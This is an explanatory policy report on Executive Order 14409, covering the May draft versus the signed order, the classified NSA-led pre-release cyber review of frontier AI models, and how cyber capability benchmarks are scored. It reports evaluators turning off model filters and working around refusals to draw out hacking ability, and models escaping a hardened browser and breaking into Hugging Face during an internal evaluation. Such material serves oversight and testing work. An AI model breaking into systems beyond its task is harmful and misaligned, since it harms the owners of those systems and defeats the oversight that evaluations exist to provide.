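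### The leaked draft and the signed order

Politico published the draft order on 22 May, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduced it in full. Talks about reviving the order were chaotic. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* reported that some AI executives privately said they were unsure what a new version would require or whether Trump would sign one.

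Senior aides eventually persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a policy indefinitely. He approved a revised order on the evening of Monday 1 June, after a White House meeting, and aides drafted the final wording on Tuesday morning. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* attributes this account to two unnamed officials. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Sacks took part in Monday's discussions. Trump signed in private on Tuesday.

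The two texts are nearly the same:

| Part of the order | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (section 1) | Credits the US lead in AI partly to a refusal to overregulate | Same |
| Defense of government systems (section 2) | Military and civilian agencies, and CISA's directives, get 30 days | Same |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws (section 2) | The Treasury forms it within 30 days | Same |
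| Grants and hiring (section 2) | 30 days to look for grant money; 60 days to expand cybersecurity hiring | Same |
| Who leads on the benchmark and scheme (section 3) | Treasury, NSA and CISA, within 60 days | Same |
| Whom they consult (section 3) | White House offices and the director of NIST | White House offices and the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Who decides which models are covered (section 3) | The NSA's director | Same |
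| Review window (section 3) | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Trusted partners (section 3) | Developers and the government select them together | Same |
| Compulsory licensing (section 3) | The section does not authorize it | Same, word for word |
| Criminal enforcement (section 4) | The attorney general gives priority to AI-assisted hacking | Same |
| General provisions (section 5) | Limited by existing law and funding; no enforceable rights | Same |

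The remaining edits are to capital letters, abbreviations and the like. The draft also numbered two paragraphs "(ii)", and the signed version corrects this.

In both texts, the window ends on the day a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Many news reports said it ended at public release, which could come weeks or months later. WIRED also wrote that the earlier proposal would have required companies to give access, but the leaked draft made access voluntary.

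Three reported concessions to Sacks were already in the draft that Trump refused to sign, so they did not result from the delay. An unnamed source told Axios that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause against compulsory licensing, and that Sacks had secured the voluntary framework and agreement that the order should cover only advanced models. Sacks may have won these concessions earlier in May, which would help explain why officials thought he was satisfied.

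The commerce secretary's new place in the consultation chain looks minor, since the director of NIST already answered to the secretary. Other agencies must now consult a cabinet member, who can object with more authority, but the department has no new decision to make. The change also did not protect CAISI, the testing unit, for long. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining it in. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, defended the unit in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which called its experts "a trusted resource" and praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models.

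### Weighing the explanations

Five explanations for the cancellation appeared in the press. They do not exclude one another.

| Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing the lead over China | Trump, on the record; also Sacks's argument, according to unnamed officials |
| Dislike of regulation | One unnamed source in Axios |
| Executives who could not attend | Four unnamed people in Politico; some of Nextgov's four unnamed sources |
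| Doubts about the Treasury's role | One unnamed technology industry source in Axios |
| Worry about sharing models with allies | The same industry source |

The fear of losing the US lead to China is the best-supported explanation. Trump gave it himself, within hours of reportedly hearing it from Sacks. The signed text also fits it, because the only part of the draft that changed much was the review window, which was the part most likely to delay a release. But Trump might have cited China only because it sounded respectable, and he never explained how a voluntary review would threaten the US lead.

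Axios's source said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". That fits his record and may explain why one phone call had such an effect. Dislike of regulation was probably not the whole reason, though, because Trump accepted the voluntary review in the June version, with a shorter window. Semafor, also citing unnamed people, reported that industry's objections had support from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, so the resistance went beyond Trump and Sacks.

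More people mentioned the missing executives than any other cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly planned to send less senior people because the invitations had come at short notice. Their absence could explain why the ceremony was postponed, and it matches the email's promise of a future date. It cannot explain why Trump said he disliked the order, or why he signed only twelve days later, after the window had been rewritten. He also signed the final version without a ceremony, which he could have done on 21 May.

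The case that the signing was called off over the Treasury's role is weak. The industry source asked what expertise the department had in finding and fixing software flaws, work that CISA and NIST normally do. That was a fair question, and CSIS raised a similar one after the signing. But the signed order kept all of the Treasury's tasks, so if Trump had objected to its role, he dropped the objection.

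Some allied governments wanted to run their own safety tests, and it was unclear whether a developer could share a model with them while the US government had it for up to 90 days. The signed order does not settle this, though its shorter window makes it less of a problem. Neither Trump nor Sacks is reported to have raised it, so it was probably an unresolved detail in the draft and not a reason for calling off the signing.

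Most likely, Sacks persuaded a president already wary of regulation that the review would slow American companies down, and the poor turnout made it easier to cancel the signing. The phone call is the least well-supported part of this account, because its contents are known only through unnamed officials, some of whom were angry about it.

### What the delay achieved

Industry gained a maximum window 60 days shorter, though still more than twice the 14 days that companies had reportedly sought. On the day of the signing, Sacks called the change "a game changer" because it let companies take part "without delaying new model releases", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The full window would still delay a release at a company that spends only a week on final checks after a model is ready to test, though not at one that already spends a month.

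The shorter limit makes less legal difference than it appears to. The scheme in the May draft was voluntary and set 90 days as a maximum, so a developer could have offered ten days or none. The change mainly affects what officials can ask for, since an agency that wants 60 days with a model can no longer cite the order in support.

Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, argued in BGR (2026) that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document. The government would still set the standard for a covered model and help choose the trusted partners, Cooksey wrote, and companies had the same reasons to fear that the scheme would become compulsory. Cooksey is right that the text changed little. Sacks had told officials before 21 May that he could accept the order if the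 window were shorter, and he got almost exactly that. But his reported warnings to Trump were about government review itself, which the signed order kept.

The delay set the government back only 12 days. Its deadlines run from the date of signing, so the clearinghouse deadline moved from 20 June to 2 July and the benchmark deadline from 20 July to 1 August. The episode may have done more damage to the way the White House makes AI policy than to the schedule.

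That was the main complaint of Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who wrote between the cancellation and the signing. They conceded that a 90-day window was a real disadvantage in a fast race, and that officials could favor some companies when helping to choose trusted partners. They still thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks. Frazier and the former White House adviser Dean Ball had earlier proposed a similar period of early access, so Frazier was not a neutral judge.

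They were most troubled that weeks of negotiation had produced about as mild a proposal as the government could write, and a few calls had been enough to stop it. The administration had no reliable way of settling disagreements about frontier AI, so policy depended on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". They argued that without an order, officials would get access to models through private arrangements with no stable rules, and that after a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House under pressure would improvise something much harsher. They wanted Congress to set stable rules.

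Trump's aides revived the order a week later with its considered text almost intact, which weakens part of this argument. The way they did so supports the rest, because Trump approved the order on a Monday night and aides finished the wording the next morning, while some industry sources still believed negotiations were going on.

In his post on 2 June, Sacks also wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos Preview. An update from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would not count. This would answer his complaint about small updates, and the White House science office likewise publicly denied that the government was overseeing all new models. But the signed order does not include this understanding, so the NSA's director is not bound by it.

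## How the review works, from designation to release

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 describes the process in little more than a page, from a developer's first inquiry to the point where outside organizations get the model. The details are in a separate voluntary framework, which the agencies had to design with developers by 1 August 2026. The government had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had access to it.

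On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been finished by its deadline but declined to describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the text with a larger group of companies at the White House. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, Axios later reported. Most public knowledge of the framework therefore comes from what unnamed people remember of a document they saw in a meeting.

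The order and these accounts together give the following route:

| Stage | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A question about a model still under development | The developer | A case for the NSA to decide |
| Designation | Results from the classified benchmark | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | A decision on whether the model is covered |
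| Government access | The model, preferably in a near-final version | Officials from several agencies | Findings, which the developer may or may not see in full |
| Trusted partners | Candidate organizations | The developer and the government together | Early access for the chosen partners |
| General release | The finished model | The developer | A product anyone can use |

### Deciding whether a model is covered

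Developers can ask about a model before they finish it, which helps them plan, but the order does not list what they must hand over when they ask. The 30 days of access apply to covered models, yet officials can't establish that a model is covered without testing it or relying on the developer's results. Any time they spend testing it first is apparently added to the 30 days. The order also sets no deadline for the decision, offers no appeal, and has no rule on whether an improved version of a covered model needs a new decision.

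Reaching an answer may take weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company first judged that a model called Astra might have reached OpenAI's own cyber threshold, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations before concluding that it had. Government testers, who know a new model less well than the people who built it, are unlikely to be much quicker.

The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials. The Treasury and NIST are not on that list. The wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA's director decides. The order tells the agencies to determine the threshold for covered models, and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director. Read strictly, this covers only setting the threshold. Most commentators assume that the director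 also decides which models exceed it, and the drafters probably meant this, since the order gives nobody else that job.

The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, because it is classified. Several unnamed sources told Axios that the framework also defines a covered frontier model in words, as a closed-source model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". In September one source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies they would know when they were making a frontier model.

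The reported definition does not match the order well. The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities and does not distinguish closed models from open ones. The definition excludes open models, but its mention of national security risks could include biological or chemical weapons. The definition may serve as a first filter, with the benchmark used to make the final determination, but that is a guess.

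### Up to 30 days of government access

Under the order, government access must come with terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The framework would reportedly put some of these terms into practice by having officials store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. People from across the administration would take part in the review, and no single office would run it.

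Axios also reported that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company would lose some or all use of its best model for up to a month, including for its own research. The limits seem more likely to apply to government employees, because the order calls for protection against insider risk, and secure storage and access logs are ordinary ways to stop officials from leaking a company's model. But a developer that missed the August meeting can't be sure without seeing the text.

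At that meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. A near-final version shows testers roughly what the public will get, including the safeguards. An earlier version would give the developer more time to fix any problems. By the time testers find a serious problem in a near-final version, the developer may already have announced a launch date, lined up customers and reserved computing capacity. Reviewing a model at the end of development, rather than during it, is also more likely to delay the launch.

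Some developers may offer more than the order asks. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic committed to giving designated government partners early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promised technical staff to work with the evaluators and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. These contributions would ease the agencies' shortage of staff and computing power, but would also make the testers partly dependent on the company whose model they were testing.

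The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release. If officials find that a model can break into well-defended networks, they can tell the developer, since the order provides for sharing assessments "as appropriate". But the developer has no duty to fix anything, and the testers have no right to retest the model or take more time. Under the order, the developer could still release the model on schedule.

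Just Security, an online law journal, argued that courts would immediately block any permit system without a basis in statute. But the government has other powers, and in June 2026 it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models already on the market. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, described the program as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". A developer with a bad test result therefore has to guess how officials would respond to a launch, with little help from the order.

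### Choosing the trusted partners

The partner stage is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. The developer and the government choose the partners together. The order sets no selection criteria, maximum number of partners, length for the stage, or way to settle disagreements. After the August meetings, it was still unclear who would qualify and whether foreign governments could, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Eligibility matters to Britain, for example, which runs its own tests.

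The order counts the 30 days back from the planned handover to partners, and provides no other date to count from when a developer goes straight to public release.

The first selections happened before the framework was ready. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners approved by Washington, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). The law firm Steptoe noted that the list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it. Also on 26 June, the government approved the return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations.

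OpenAI described its own arrangement a little differently, as a limited preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the statement. Telling officials who is taking part gives them less control than asking their permission. But OpenAI had limited the launch at the government's request, so the difference may have mattered little in practice. General release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI said it did not believe that this kind of process "should become the long-term default".

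Early access to a model can also give a software company an advantage over its competitors. Ropes & Gray warned that the framework might create a tier of companies with preferential access to the most capable models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warned that without public rules, an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. That example is hypothetical and would require the developer's cooperation, but nothing in the order would forbid it.

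The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing partners based on what they do. Officials could reply that they need discretion, because which organizations most need a model depends on what it can break, and that attackers could use a public list of partners to look for a way in. The second point is a good reason to keep the names private, but not the criteria. General criteria would also let officials choose among the organizations that met them.

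The partner stage may matter for longer than the drafters expected. They treated partners as organizations that get a model before the public does, but increasingly the public never gets the least restricted version. Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for people and organizations vetted through its own programs. OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available but to limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and then to a program for defenders. If the government helps choose who is in such groups, it could influence access to the strongest hacking tools for as long as they are useful.

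### General release and after

The developer decides when to release the model. The government issues no certificate, and the order does not provide for retesting the model afterwards. Yet developers change their safeguards after launch and users find ways around them, so the review can become outdated quickly.

Unnamed sources told Axios that the framework also lacks a process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. This omission is serious because a model can do damage before its developer has consulted the NSA. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that during an internal cyber evaluation its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but Congress has passed no equivalent law.

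### Who has taken part so far

Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that by 24 June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review, and the White House was urging Meta to do the same. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the August meeting, and Nolan reported that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. That commitment is weaker than it may appear, because these were staff-level meetings about a voluntary scheme, and no official list of participants is public.

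The best-documented cases come from before the framework was complete. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed the government's work with Anthropic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its work with OpenAI before the general release of GPT-5.6, and early access to Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google announced on 21 July. CAISI tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards for Fable 5, even though the order does not mention CAISI. Anthropic said it had dealt with CAISI, the Treasury, two White House offices and unnamed national security agencies.

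Much less is public about reviews since August. On 1 September, OpenAI explained how it had prepared Astra for release. It described its own tests, its safeguards and several weeks of delay but did not mention a federal review, though one may have taken place. About a week later, more than a month after the agencies had met their deadline for writing the framework, Axios' sources said that companies still did not know how to engage the government, who would review the models, or how to define a covered one. A White House official said that work to implement the framework was continuing.

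### Capability or compute as the trigger

Executive Order 14409 uses a capability threshold, whereas Biden's order relied mainly on a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. The type of threshold affects which models the government sees and when it learns about them.

A compute threshold is easier to administer. A developer can estimate a model's compute in advance, and an agency can check the estimate against chips and electricity bills. The government can also publish the threshold, because it would not help an attacker.

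But compute is an indirect measure of danger. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so they took the same computation to train, but Anthropic considered only one of them safe for general use. A small model specialized for hacking could fall under the threshold, while a huge model with little hacking skill would exceed it. Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach the same ability halved each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later. Its developer would no longer have to report it, although it would be just as dangerous.

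A capability threshold addresses the danger directly, but testers can apply it only once there is a model to test. It also takes judgment. OpenAI publishes its highest cyber threshold, which it calls "Critical". A model meets it in either of two ways:

- it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity and without human help;
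- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Determining whether a model meets either condition requires more than a single score. OpenAI combined benchmarks with expert assessments, in which Astra broke out of a hardened web browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system.

Officials must also decide whether the threshold should move. If it stays fixed, more and more models will exceed it, and the agencies will end up reviewing products well behind the frontier. The framework's reported reference to "state-of-the-art" capabilities suggests a threshold that rises with the best models, which would keep the number of reviews down. But a company six months behind could then skip the review for a model as dangerous as one the government had recently examined. A rising threshold makes sense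 if the main purpose is early warning of new abilities, but a fixed one is better for preventing misuse, at least until defenders have caught up.

An agency could combine the two kinds of trigger, using compute to decide which developers should notify it and capability tests to decide which models need a full review. The order uses only the capability tests, so it depends on developers coming forward.

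### How many models are under review at once

The review needs people with clearances, hacking skills and time. Little's law, a basic result in the study of queues, gives a rough idea of how many. Over a long period, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays:

models under review = arrivals per month × months of review

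At the pace Neil Chilson counted, two new models a month, the formula gives two models under review at once with 30-day reviews (2 × 1) and six with 90-day reviews (2 × 3). If only one model in three turned out to be covered, the load would fall in proportion:

| Models that get a full review | 30-day reviews | 90-day reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (2 a month) | 2 | 6 |
| One in three (about 0.67 a month) | 0.67 | 2 |

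The last row leaves out the work of determining which models are covered. If that takes two weeks per model, two submissions a month would mean one model in screening at any time (2 × 0.5), compared with 0.67 in full review.

These are averages, and launches aren't evenly spaced. If the two models a month came at random times and each had a 30-day review, four or more would be under review about one-seventh of the time. The bunching is probably worse in practice, because competitors time their launches to match one another. An agency staffed only for the average would often be short of people.

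The time limit determines whether a shortage of testers delays models or makes testing less thorough. For example, a single team might need 30 days to test one model thoroughly, while two new models arrive each month. If developers had to wait for the results, the backlog would grow by one model a month, and a model submitted at the end of the first year would wait about a year for its turn. The 30-day limit prevents this because the developer can go ahead when the window closes, but the team has to split its time, so each model gets about half the testing it needs.

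OpenAI wants this protection. In its response to the order, it argued that developers should remain responsible for release decisions and that shortages of government capacity should not delay a launch, according to longform.social's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance*. That is fair to developers, who can't control how many testers the government hires. But it also means that a shortage would be hard for outsiders to see, because it would lead to superficial classified testing instead of long delays.

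The government seems to have started the work without enough experts. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico in June that there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", PYMNTS reported. Khan had served the other party and was criticizing the administration's handling of Anthropic and OpenAI, but the order's timetable supports his point. It gave the agencies 60 days to build the benchmark and design the framework, and 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists, so the work had to begin before most new staff could arrive.

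### The case against secret criteria

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) compares the scheme with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish their criteria and keep records that courts and outside experts can eventually examine. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary to Congress. Smaller companies, researchers and journalists can't tell where the threshold is, how the agencies set it, or whether they apply it consistently.

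Hickok also gave the main reason for classifying the benchmark, which is that a foreign government could use it to work out which exploits American officials can and can't detect. A second reason is that public test questions can end up in the data developers use to train new models, and a good score may then show only that a model has seen the answers. OpenAI built a private set of newer flaws for Astra because of that concern.

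Both reasons apply to the test questions, but they do not justify hiding the procedure. A company needs to know whom to contact, how officials will store its model and whether it may keep using the model during the review, and none of that would help an attacker. Even the threshold could probably be public in general terms, since OpenAI publishes one without revealing any exploits. The order does not classify the framework. Asked why it was secret, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" something to everyone, which does not explain the secrecy.

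On 9 September, more than two dozen organizations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. But they wanted the framework's standards, requirements and structure made public, partly so that Congress could learn from them while working on AI legislation. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued earlier that month to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

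Secrecy may also be spreading to civilian testing. Hickok cited reports from June that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI and its British counterpart still released their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 after July's tests. If the government publishes assessments only of foreign models, the public will learn more about the dangers of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

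### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a flaw, no outside expert can catch it. A benchmark that is too easy would bring in harmless models and waste the reviewers' time. If it is too hard, or measures the wrong skill, a dangerous model could go unreviewed.

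The argument for the NSA is that it has hacking expertise and access to classified material that CAISI may lack. The director must also consult other agencies, although their advice is not binding. These are good reasons to give the NSA a large part in the tests, but they do not justify leaving its work unchecked.

As a remedy, the Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centers, independent organizations that work mainly for a government sponsor. It named centers at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. The Defense Department would designate them as outside assessors, and federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar division of labor to approve cloud computing services. Because these centers take little outside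 work and no money from AI developers, they would have no stake in whether a model counted as covered.

The obvious drawback is delay. The Federation replied that the centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and suitable staff, so the burden would be manageable. That addresses the time needed to set up the centers better than the time they would add to each review. At a pace of two models a month, if an assessor added a week per model, the average number under review would rise by about half a model. The simplest way to limit the delay would be for the centers to check the benchmark before any model arrives, then look at individual decisions only in close cases.

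A deeper problem is that several of the centers that would do the assessing, though independent of developers, depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch technical mistakes but would be less likely to tell the department that it had set the threshold in the wrong place. Nolan quoted Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI oversight, who argued that the job belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

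The NSA's role may also deter foreign developers. Ropes & Gray noted that a foreign company might raise security concerns in its own country by giving its model to an American spy agency for classified tests. Since the scheme is voluntary, such a company would probably stay out.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

According to Gold, the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions, though Forlini's sources said "a variety of smaller companies" were at the August meeting. Companies that work with open-weight models told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit one.

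The signatories of the coalition letter feared that a framework known only to the largest companies would help entrench them. Stan (2026) made the same complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A large laboratory that has read the framework can plan its launches around it and may have helped write it, while a smaller one may not learn that its model is covered until the model is almost ready to ship. Developers outside the scheme also can't offer a government-reviewed model, which a hospital or bank may prefer even though the review has no pass mark.

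A company left out of the review avoids a month of testing, the legal work of negotiating terms and the risk that its secrets leak. If its models are well behind the frontier, these benefits probably outweigh any loss of prestige. The balance changes as its models improve, because it then faces the review for the first time, while its competitors already know how it works.

The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, whose developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it. The government can test an open model without permission after release, as it did with Kimi K3, but by then it can only warn people.

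The administration's choice to exclude open models is easier to understand as competition policy. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the administration feared "a closed AI oligopoly" more than it feared Chinese competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies. Both remarks appeared in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

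Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, replied in the same article that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, because it relies on developers choosing to cooperate. He is right, and covering open models would not have led Moonshot AI to submit its models to the NSA. But it would have given American open-weight developers a way to have their models tested before a release they can't reverse. The order would allow this, since its definition of a covered model does not depend on whether the weights are public.

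## How a cyber capability benchmark is run and what its score means

Because the federal benchmark is classified, outsiders have to infer its method from tests that UK AISI, CAISI and others have described publicly. The federal version may differ in detail, but its designers face the same choices. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, directs the agencies to "develop and maintain" a benchmarking process, so they will probably keep revising it.

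### From a threat to a set of tasks

Testers start by describing the harm they fear. If they fear that amateurs will use a model to attack hospitals, they should measure how much it helps an unskilled person, whereas for automated attacks they should have the model work alone. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is about automated attacks, and part of it concerns exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and what counts as hardened. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the Forum concedes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating thresholds for them can be challenging.

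The next job is to build tasks that stand in for the threat. Public tests cover different parts of an attack:

| Ability | Public example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws | FrontierCyber | Meet a set security goal against real software or hardware |
| Exploiting a known flaw | ExploitBench | Turn 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks |
| Solving hacking puzzles | CTF-Archive | Retrieve hidden text in 285 capture-the-flag challenges |
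| Taking over a network | The Last Ones, Zero Energy | Get from a starting point on a simulated network to control of its key systems |

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can exploit flaws in a JavaScript engine. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. The scoring program checks for 16 "flags", or signs of progress. The easy ones include crashing the engine. The hardest is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run whatever the attacker wants.

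ExploitBench does not measure skill at finding flaws, because the patch shows the model where the flaw is. It is still a realistic test of one common danger, since attackers also study patches and then target people who have not installed them.

### Tools, budget and effort

A language model on its own only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. They also set a limit, usually in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI allowed 300 messages per flaw on ExploitBench and one million tokens per CTF-Archive challenge. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens on its harder capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. The two agencies' token limits are not directly comparable, because CAISI gives less weight to tokens that the model only reads, but the gap is still large.

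Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Part of this is getting past refusals. For its capability tests, CAISI had the filters around the American models turned off but left the refusals that developers had trained into the models. How often a model refuses can depend heavily on how a request is worded. For example, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks.

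The token limit can affect a score as much as refusals do, so a low score may mean only that the testers stopped the model early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) examined ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and found that all ten models' scores were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the scores of three out of five models were still rising at 100 million.

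There is no standard way to correct scores for the token budget, because its effect varies between benchmarks. Raising the budget on HealthBench, a medical test, from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added about 0.3 points, while a tenfold increase on a set of hard mathematics problems added almost 12. Newer models also tended to reach higher scores at large budgets, so an agency that kept the same small budget for years could miss much of the progress it was meant to detect. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against budgets instead of one number, and comparing generations of models at the same budget.

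Evaluators also choose whether to tell the model when it has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added about 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and about nine when they did not. UK AISI's cyber tests gave this feedback, which seems fair because an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit has worked.

In early 2026 the government's CAISI released draft guidance on these choices, NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices for making such tests valid, transparent and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, pointed out that tests of agents, which use tools over many steps, raise further problems. These include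 the agent's reliability, the design of its scaffold and the setup of the sandbox, the sealed environment it works in. Executive Order 14409 does not require the agencies to follow NIST's guidance when they build the classified benchmark.

### Turning results into a score

CAISI's July 2026 results for three American models show how much the ranking depends on the test. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which measure how much a score might vary by chance.

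| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |

Mythos Preview was far ahead at writing exploits on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 did at least as well on the CTF-Archive puzzles. GPT-5.5's five-point lead is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. A threshold of 50% on ExploitBench would cover only Mythos Preview. The same threshold on CTF-Archive would cover Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, while Opus 4.8 scored too close to 50% to tell whether it should be covered.

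Because ExploitBench gives partial credit, a model can score points without completing an exploit. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% without achieving arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. A threshold of 30% of the flags would have covered Kimi K3, but a rule requiring even one complete exploit would not. Partial credit is useful for early warning because it shows that a model is getting close, but complete exploits matter more for deciding whether a model can already do serious damage.

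To combine several tests into one scale, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from human exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

A computer then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI sets the scale so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of completing a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

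This method can be used to compare models that took different tests, which would help an agency that keeps replacing its tasks. But it assumes that a single number can describe a model's hacking skill, which the table suggests is only roughly true. The estimate is also less precise when it is based on few tests. Kimi K3's came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than the others.

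### When a score is close to the threshold

Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model solves 30 of 50 tasks. Its score is 60%, which looks like a clear pass. But the 50 tasks are only a sample of the many similar ones that the testers could have written, and a different 50 would have given a different score. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, estimates the range:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

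Here p is the share of tasks solved, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, the result is 0.593 ± 0.131, or about 46% to 72%. The threshold lies inside that range, so the test does not show whether the model is above it.

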